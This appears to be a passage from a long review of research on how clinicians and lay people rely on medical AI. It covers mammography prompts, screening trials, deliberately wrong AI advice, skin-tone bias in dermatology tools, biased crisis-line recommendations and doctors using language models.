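The readers with marks had all used the program in the earlier trial, and nobody told them that it would miss far more this time. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, five said the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Some readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks. Alberdi and colleagues also suspect that some noticed a cancer but decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. That would be using the program for diagnosis, which was not its purpose. There is some sense in this, because a program that marks so many healthy areas gives some reassurance when it marks nothing. The habit failed here because a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, a far higher share than any screening clinic would see.

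Patient Care, a medical trade publication, reported a smaller effect in another test of computer marks. Detection rose from 82.7% to 83.1% for marked cancers and fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for unmarked ones. At those rates, a program would have to mark about 95% of cancers to help readers find more cancers than it made them miss. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms that US radiologists had read with and without computer marks in ordinary practice, and found that the marks did not improve accuracy.

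### Why the best readers may have lost most

The average effect can be zero even when computer marks help some readers and hinder others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial, in which all 50 readers had seen the same 180 cases both with and without marks. They measured each reader's skill without marks as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. Someone who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader 1. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers also rated the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by how many readers missed it without marks, then modelled how the effect of the marks varied with skill and difficulty.

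Marks raised the 44 weaker readers' detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. They lowered the six strongest readers' detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%, which is below the 29% that the weaker readers detected without help. The weaker readers gained about 32 correct decisions out of nearly 2,000, and the strongest lost about 13 out of 90.

The program had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. So it mostly pointed out cancers that nearly everyone could see, and gave little help with the ones where skill made a difference. The cancers it missed were mostly the same ones that the strongest readers missed.

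Thirteen decisions by six people is thin evidence, though, and another trial would have to confirm the finding. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after looking at the results. People picked for a high score tend to score lower next time by chance alone, but Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the finding, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to how many cancers they found.

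### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

Newer software can suggest a diagnosis as well as a place to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

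| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. Dratsch told the radiology society RSNA that he had expected the suggestions to affect less experienced colleagues, but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

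Nobody in the experiment worked without suggestions, so the accuracy of about 80% includes whatever help the right suggestions gave. Reading the figures as a fall from 80% to 20%, as people often do, can therefore overstate the harm from wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20.

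The 30% error rate is also far higher than a screening programme would accept. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists would score about 71% overall and the inexperienced ones 62%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded to them in the same way, the scores would be 80% and 77%. But they might well respond differently, since people's reliance on a tool tends to change with its accuracy. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring ratings lead to the same action. The experiment is good evidence that specialists can be misled and that experience partly protects them, but it can't be used to estimate how many of a hospital's patients would be affected.

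*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2026 eye-tracking experiment that includes the missing comparison. Taib and colleagues had the same ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the error rate is again unrealistic, but the drop is larger than the one Alberdi's team found two decades earlier.

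### AI in screening programmes

Large screening programmes have so far reported better results with AI, although these experiments might lead one to expect worse. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and marks on suspicious areas.

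| MASAI result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had shown a smaller gain in detection that narrowly missed statistical significance, but the gain in the full trial was significant. Another concern was that AI might lead radiologists to miss dangerous cancers that would then surface before the next screening. In the final results, published in 2026, the rate of such cancers was slightly lower with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a substantial increase.

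Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later or would never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but treating a harmless one does only damage. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

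*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a different arrangement, used at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every case. The software labelled the least suspicious cases as normal. If a radiologist cleared a case that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Among some 460,000 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, rather than having cases assigned at random, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for.

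In Britain, researchers have tested Google's software as a replacement for one of the two readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports results on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS. The software identified 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). Both detection rates look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted many cancers that emerged long after the mammogram. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers saw no systematic differences between demographic groups. But when they ran the software on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging a mammogram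 as suspicious because the images differed from the earlier ones.

### How biased readers can still produce better results

One reason for the better results is that sorting limits the harm from complacency. Suppose that 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that software puts 7 of them in the high-risk group and 1 in the low-risk group. If radiologists relax over the low-risk cases and their detection rate there falls from 50% to 25%, the programme finds 0.25 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. If closer attention to the high-risk cases raises the detection rate there from 75% to 90%, it finds about one more. The programme would therefore find more cancers overall even if radiologists were very complacent about low scores. However, a woman whose cancer the software scored as low-risk would be less likely to have it detected, which the average detection rate doesn't show.

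The timing of the software's opinion also matters. The German alert appears only after the radiologist has cleared the case, so it can't discourage the initial search. Its worst effect is an unnecessary second look. But the "normal" label appears before the radiologist searches and gives them a reason to search less.

Software that acts as the second reader doesn't influence the first reader. Bias can still enter when the two disagree and someone has to decide between them, since that person may defer to the software or dismiss it too readily. Only one of the 22 readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had used AI before. Before the test, the readers gained some experience with the tool by going through 100 cases that showed its verdict next to the correct answer.

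### Experience with other kinds of image

Three experiments outside breast screening compared people with different amounts of experience and recorded their decisions both without AI and after seeing wrong AI output.

| Task | Group | Right without AI | Right after wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing ear infections from photographs | Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| | Doctors with 11 or more years' experience | 56% | 36% |
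| Finding abnormalities on arm and hand X-rays | Student radiographers | 59% | 49% |
| | Qualified radiographers | 69% | 64% |
| Clearing brain scans with no aneurysm | Inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% |
| | Very experienced readers | 63% | 63% |

In the largest experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students, first without advice and then with advice from an invented AI that was wrong on three of them. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the advice. The researchers conclude that wrong advice did not mislead the most experienced doctors, but those doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students' did.

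The conclusion rests on a score that divides the number of right answers people gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept. The researchers treat any score below 1 as a good sign, and the most experienced doctors scored 0.9. But a score of 0.9 means they gave up 47% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Their hold rate was about 53%, compared with 42% for students, and their switch rate was about 60%, compared with 48%. They judged the advice better than the students did but lost as many points, because they had more right answers to lose.

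Not all of these changes were due to the AI. Participants abandoned 9% of their right answers even when the AI agreed with them, presumably because they were unsure and saw the photograph differently the second time. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder than the rest, so participants had less reason to trust their first answers.

The X-ray experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used real software that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Students said they had changed their minds after seeing its verdict 33% of the time, and qualified radiographers 19%. Average accuracy still rose after the verdict, from 50% to 54% for students and from 57% to 65% for radiographers. Before the verdict, participants saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image had most influenced the software.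 On X-rays that showed an abnormality, the heatmap lowered accuracy from 66% to 58%, and the verdict then raised it to 72%. Each participant judged only three examinations, many of them on a phone, and the differences in accuracy between students and radiographers were not statistically significant.

The brain-scan experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), is the only one of the three in which experience fully protected readers against the false alarms. It had only three readers at each level of experience, so the result may not apply to experts in general.

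Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and then again two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of consultations it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

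The 7% figure can't be compared directly with the 54% from the ear experiment, because the two use different denominators. In the ear experiment, people who were right gave up their answer in 54% of the cases where the AI was wrong. These reversals made up only 3% of all decisions, because the AI was seldom wrong and people were often wrong already. A hospital needs the share of all decisions to know how many patients are at risk, and the hold rate to know whether its staff can catch the tool's mistakes.

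Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. They call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number seen earlier. But averaging two independent estimates is sensible when they are about equally good. Weighting them equally is a mistake only if either the AI or the expert is clearly better.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

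Experiments with planted errors are designed to catch people trusting a tool too much, and can easily miss people trusting it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) hired 180 radiologists to judge chest X-rays and varied whether they saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The radiologists gave the probability of each disease, so the researchers could compare how far the AI moved their estimates with how far it should have.

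The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. With the AI, their accuracy improved when its prediction was confident or when they were unsure themselves, and fell when its prediction was uncertain or when they had been certain.

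Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before the X-ray is read, and the radiologist and the AI each estimate 70% from the image. The radiologist should now be about 84% sure if the two estimates are based on separate evidence, but only about 70% sure if both estimates are based on the same faint shadow.

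This is consistent with the mammogram experiment, because a radiologist can give the software too little weight overall and still abandon right answers in the cases where it is wrong. If radiologists already give it too little weight, a general warning to be sceptical could make matters worse. Radiologists also took longer with AI. Partly for that reason, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly. MASAI also divided up the work, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

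Other experiments don't test wrong advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Some of the X-rays showed a small pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, which is easy to miss and can become dangerous. After the AI marked the spot, doctors said they would order a more detailed scan in 62% of the cases where they had at first seen nothing. But the experiment shows only how doctors could benefit from AI, because every AI output was correct.

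### Whether doctors lose skill

Relying on AI could also make doctors worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around a suspected growth as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites two randomised trials in which the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

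In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without the software at four Polish centres that had already introduced it into routine practice. They compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

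The comparison has no control group of doctors who worked through the same months without getting the software, so another change during those months could explain the fall. Patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

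Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They might have got used to waiting for a box, searched less actively when none could appear, and recovered within days of giving up the software. A decline in their ability to recognise adenomas would take longer to repair, but three months of data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that measured the effect directly, and proposes that clinics regularly test how well their doctors do without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand. A clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrived and 800 after to reliably detect a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. The doctors in that study averaged about 42 each in the first three months, so a single doctor would need almost five years to complete each set of 800. Clinics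 would have to pool their results, which would then show how the group had changed rather than any one doctor.

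## Skin diagnosis and biased medical advice

People with a rash usually see a primary-care doctor before a dermatologist, and many now show a photo of it to a search engine or chatbot first. Similar software may therefore advise specialists, generalists and patients, who differ greatly in how well they could judge the rash without help. Most rashes and moles are harmless, but a few are melanomas, lymphomas or early signs of Lyme disease.

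*CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer diagnostic software, explains that redness, a main early sign of infections, burns and pressure sores, often appears purple, brown or grey on dark skin. Most collections of training images show mainly light skin, so software trained on them misses early disease in darker-skinned patients. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a language model that diagnoses skin conditions.

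Advice can lead to unfair outcomes in three ways. The tool may make more errors for one group, as software trained on light skin does for patients with dark skin. The tool may be equally accurate for everyone, but its users may miss more of its errors for one group because they know less about how disease looks in those patients. Or users may show selective adherence, accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Better training images can fix only the tool's errors. Users who can't judge the advice for some patients need training or a specialist's help, and neither will necessarily stop people from following advice selectively.

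### A fair tool and a wider gap

For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues recruited doctors from 39 countries, including trainees, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The doctors saw photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 diseases and knew nothing else about the patients. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. If the software's suggestion differed from theirs, they saw it and could ignore it, add it to their list or put it at the top. They learned the right answer before moving on.

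Without help, dermatologists had the right disease among their three answers 38% of the time, and primary-care doctors 19%. These scores are low partly because a single photograph leaves out the patient's history and symptoms. Both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin than on light skin. That gap is about a tenth of the dermatologists' accuracy and a fifth of the primary-care doctors'. Primary-care doctors whose patients were mostly or all white did seven points worse on dark skin.

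Half the doctors used real software that named the right disease for 47% of the images. The other half used a version meant to imitate future software, in which the researchers had secretly corrected 65% of the errors, raising its accuracy to 84%. Each version was about equally accurate for light and dark skin. On the eight diseases that made up most of the set, the real software was right for 56% of images of light skin and 58% of images of dark skin.

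With the real software, the share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. The improved version added about eight more points. Wrong suggestions displaced a correct leading diagnosis less than 2% of the time. But the real software widened the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by five points. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

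Groh and colleagues suggest that the software prompted primary-care doctors to consider diseases they didn't know how to rule out on dark skin. That might lead them to accept wrong suggestions, but the results are more consistent with them rejecting correct ones. The gap also widened by five points on a more lenient measure, which counted a doctor as correct if the right disease was among their original three answers or was a suggestion they had added. Adding a wrong suggestion can't lower that score, so the most likely explanation is that primary-care doctors added correct suggestions less often when the patient had dark skin.

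About two-thirds of the images showed light skin, so an average gain of nine points and a five-point difference between the groups imply gains of roughly 10.6 points for light skin and 5.6 for dark. If the doctors' errors were independent of the software's, and wrong suggestions did no harm, primary-care doctors who were initially wrong moved a correct suggestion to the top of their list about 22% of the time for light skin and 11% for dark.

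A fair tool can therefore widen the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, because a correct suggestion helps only if the doctor recognises that it is correct. If the primary-care doctors had accepted correct suggestions equally often for both groups, the gap would have narrowed slightly, since they had more mistakes to correct on dark skin. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem. In a clinic, dermatologists might catch some of the errors, because these doctors said they would refer patients with dark skin 4.4 percentage points more often.

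The screen layout also had a large effect. The top button let some doctors keep their own diagnoses, while for others it made the software's suggestion their leading diagnosis. Putting the "keep" button first lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 points for dermatologists and seven for primary-care doctors, probably because it made them less likely to choose a correct suggestion as their leading diagnosis.

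### When a better tool narrows the gap

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, using software trained to perform about equally well across skin tones. In the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, 623 lay people judged whether moles were harmless or melanomas, and 153 primary-care doctors named skin diseases from photographs. Each person saw 12 images. The software was right on ten of them for lay people and on an average of 9.5 for doctors.

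| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Skin-tone gap without AI | Skin-tone gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 69.7% | 75.8% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Primary-care doctors | 11.5% | 33.0% | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |

The lay people scored higher only because they chose between two options, while the doctors had to name the disease. The gaps narrowed slightly, and the margins of error before and after the advice overlap widely.

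Xu and colleagues, who include Groh, think the software's accuracy explains why the two studies differ. They read the earlier results as showing that the gap grew with the 47% version and shrank with the 84% version. The earlier article does not draw that contrast, but there is good reason to expect it. If all doctors simply adopted the answers of an equally accurate tool, their patients would get equally accurate diagnoses despite the doctors' uneven knowledge.

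Doctors defer more to a more accurate tool. On images where both versions in the earlier experiment gave the same answer, primary-care doctors accepted the suggestion 61% of the time with the more accurate version and 54% with the other. For dermatologists, the rates were 47% and 40%. Deferring to an even-handed tool can make decisions fairer, but doctors who defer more also repeat more of the tool's mistakes.

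### Explanations for patients and doctors

Xu and colleagues also tested four ways of presenting the software's answer. Some people saw only the answer and its confidence level. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how each changed lay people's accuracy.

| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
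|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong. For example, when the software mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the language model supported the mistake by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. A dermatologist could weigh that remark against the mole's other features, but a lay person has little knowledge with which to judge it.

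Even so, lay people who were given written explanations improved by 7.7 points overall, compared with 4.8 for those who saw only the answer, because the software was usually right. Based on the figures in the table, written explanations would improve accuracy more than the answer alone whenever the software was right more than about 58% of the time. But the difference in overall accuracy between the four formats was not statistically significant.

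Most of the average gain came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by about 11 points across all four formats. Half the images showed harmless moles and the overall gain was about six points, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. The advice would have spared some people needless worry, but it did little to help them find cancers.

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the primary-care doctors' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the doctors also had few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. They were right 11.5% of the time without help and received an average of 2.5 wrong suggestions each, which works out to about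 0.3 such diagnoses per doctor.

The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the task, and found a larger share of "deferential" people among them. They called people deferential if they were correct only on images the software also got right. But a doctor who ignored the software could fit this definition too. With an 11.5% chance of being right on each image, that doctor would have about a three in four chance of missing every image the software got wrong. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that clinical training protects people from bad advice.

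The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had been less accurate to begin with, because people who know less are more likely to miss those images anyway. It also complicates the results on timing. When doctors saw a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were deferential rose by 19 points, but final accuracy was about the same in either order.

### Dermatologists who hardly used the advice

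Specialists can also reject advice that would help them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After rating each lesion, the dermatologists saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five of the 24 pictures.

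The dermatologists were right 64% of the time alone and 65% with the AI. They would have been right 79% of the time if they had always copied the AI. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, and they switched to the right answer in only 139 of them, a switch rate of 10%. Their hold rate of 86% is weak evidence of good judgment, because someone who ignored the AI completely would have a hold rate of 100%.

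The dermatologists were also poor at telling good advice from bad, as the two rates show. They gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so wrong advice changed the outcome more often than right advice did. Part of this comes from the scoring, which counted any mark near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a small move could spoil a right answer, while correcting a wrong one might take a large move. The dermatologists gave slightly more weight to right advice, measured by how far they moved their marks, but on average they moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI.

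More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. However, those with over five years' experience gained 1.1 points from it, compared with 0.7 points for the others, and this difference was not significant.

The dermatologists in Groh's experiment gained nine points from software that was much less accurate. One likely reason is that they learned the right answer after each image and could see when the software had helped, whereas Küper's participants learned how the AI had done only at the end. The form of the advice may also matter, because the name of a disease can give a doctor something new to check for in the image, while a rating of "83% malignant" does not.

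Underreliance can be unfair as well as inaccurate. A doctor who ignores an even-handed tool keeps whatever gap in skill they already had.

### Instructions and descriptions from a biased model

The researchers in the skin experiments tried to make their software fair, but Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) deliberately used biased software in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They had 438 clinicians and 516 lay people read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and choose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions told participants to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. Police can endanger a man who is not violent, and a violent man can endanger medical staff sent without police.

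The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it identified him as Muslim or left out his religion. One group decided without advice. The others saw advice from a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The biased version recommended calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers needed only 2,000 short example sentences to bias the model this way.

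Participants received the advice either as an instruction to call for police help or as a description of the call as flagged by the model for risk of violence. When the model did not recommend the police, the descriptive version showed no flag. The table compares the odds of choosing the police for each group. A ratio of 1 means race or religion made no difference. If participants sent the police to 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they sent the police to about 40% of African-American men.

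| Comparison | No advice | Instruction from biased model | Description from biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim men vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people: African-American vs white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people: Muslim men vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased instructions differed significantly from 1. Clinical training gave little protection, although the decision was only partly medical. The summaries stated the man's race, which may have made participants careful about race. The researchers therefore could not rule out that participants had biases of their own.

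These disparities came mainly from the model. The unbiased model recommended calling the police equally often for every group. If participants had been more willing to follow that recommendation for African-American or Muslim men, they would probably have treated the groups differently even under its instructions, but they showed no significant difference. The experiment therefore gives no sign of selective adherence, though the open mention of race could have suppressed that too.

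Descriptive flags prevented the disparity because people largely ignored them. When the biased model told clinicians to call the police, the odds that they did so were 2.8 times as high as when it recommended medical help. When it showed a flag instead, the odds were 0.87 times as high as with no flag, which is not a statistically significant difference. Lay people ignored flags from both models, but clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent, with odds 1.57 times as high. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable.

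Describing a risk is thus safer than giving an instruction when the tool is biased, but good advice may then go unused. The pilots' icing displays posed a similar choice. *Owning Decisions*, a 2024 philosophy paper, argues that even systems that only describe can favour certain goals and values. In the crisis-line experiment, participants knew they should call the police if the man might be violent, so flagging violence was close to recommending that call.

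### Whether explanations expose the bias

If clinicians could see why a model gave its answer, they might notice when its reasons were bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They showed clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states a series of patients, some with predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without explanations, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

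Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by just over 11 percentage points, and adding explanations reduced the loss only to about nine, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave clinicians a chance to spot the problem. But highlighting the area a model used doesn't tell a clinician that the area is irrelevant. A busy clinician may assume that it contains signs of disease, especially if the diagnosis sounds reasonable. Patients in the group the model is biased against would then get worse diagnoses,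 even though the explanation showed evidence of the bias.

Explanations have helped in other experiments. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations and 34 did better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw AI predictions for brain scans. Highlighting the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. Neither experiment shows that an explanation would reveal a systematic bias, which clinicians may be able to recognise only by comparing many patients.

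## Medical chatbots

Doctors, nurses and patients can ask the same chatbot the same question, but they differ in how well they can describe a case and judge the answer. Most experiments on this use vignettes (written descriptions of patients) because wrong advice about a vignette can't hurt anyone.

### Doctors with and without a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Both groups could use their usual reference works and had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps they would take.

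Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Results were similar for senior doctors and trainees.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the gap between the doctors and GPT-4 may come from differences in how the doctors and the researchers prompted the model. The researchers had refined their instructions over several rounds. The doctors got no training, and nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once before. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. A doctor could earn up to 12 points per case for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses but only two for the final diagnosis, and a language model can write such lists much faster than a person. Because the doctors submitted only their final answers, the scores don't show whether they rejected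 good advice, as radiologists sometimes do, or never got it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* relies on this trial alone when it reports that AI has not improved doctors' open-ended diagnosis. A later trial in Pakistan gave a very different result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that doctors who could consult a language model averaged 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 doctors completed it.

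All of these doctors had training in AI, including the use of language models, and the researchers conclude that such training is critical. But both groups had it, so the trial measured only the benefit of having the model. The doctors without the model also scored far below their American counterparts, so the model had more room to raise scores. Even with training, doctors who used the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone.

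*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks. Its own experiment tested spoken AI suggestions given while doctors were still gathering information, and found a sign of overreliance.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, examines what happens when a chatbot is wrong. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, while the rest could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the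 six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Advice without planted errors | Errors planted in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the score by an average of 14 points and the share of correct leading diagnoses by 18 points across all six cases. If the errors did not affect the doctors' performance on the three cases without them, the losses on the other three were twice as large, at 28 points for the score and about 37 for the leading diagnosis.

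The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without the chatbot. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors with AI training averaged only 42.6% without a language model. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, even advice that was wrong half the time did more good than harm. The later trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison. Its 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but it may have protected them to some extent.

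*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine doctors, who were recruited through a paid online panel without a check of their credentials. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 recommendations that GPT-4 had written in advance, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the right ones.

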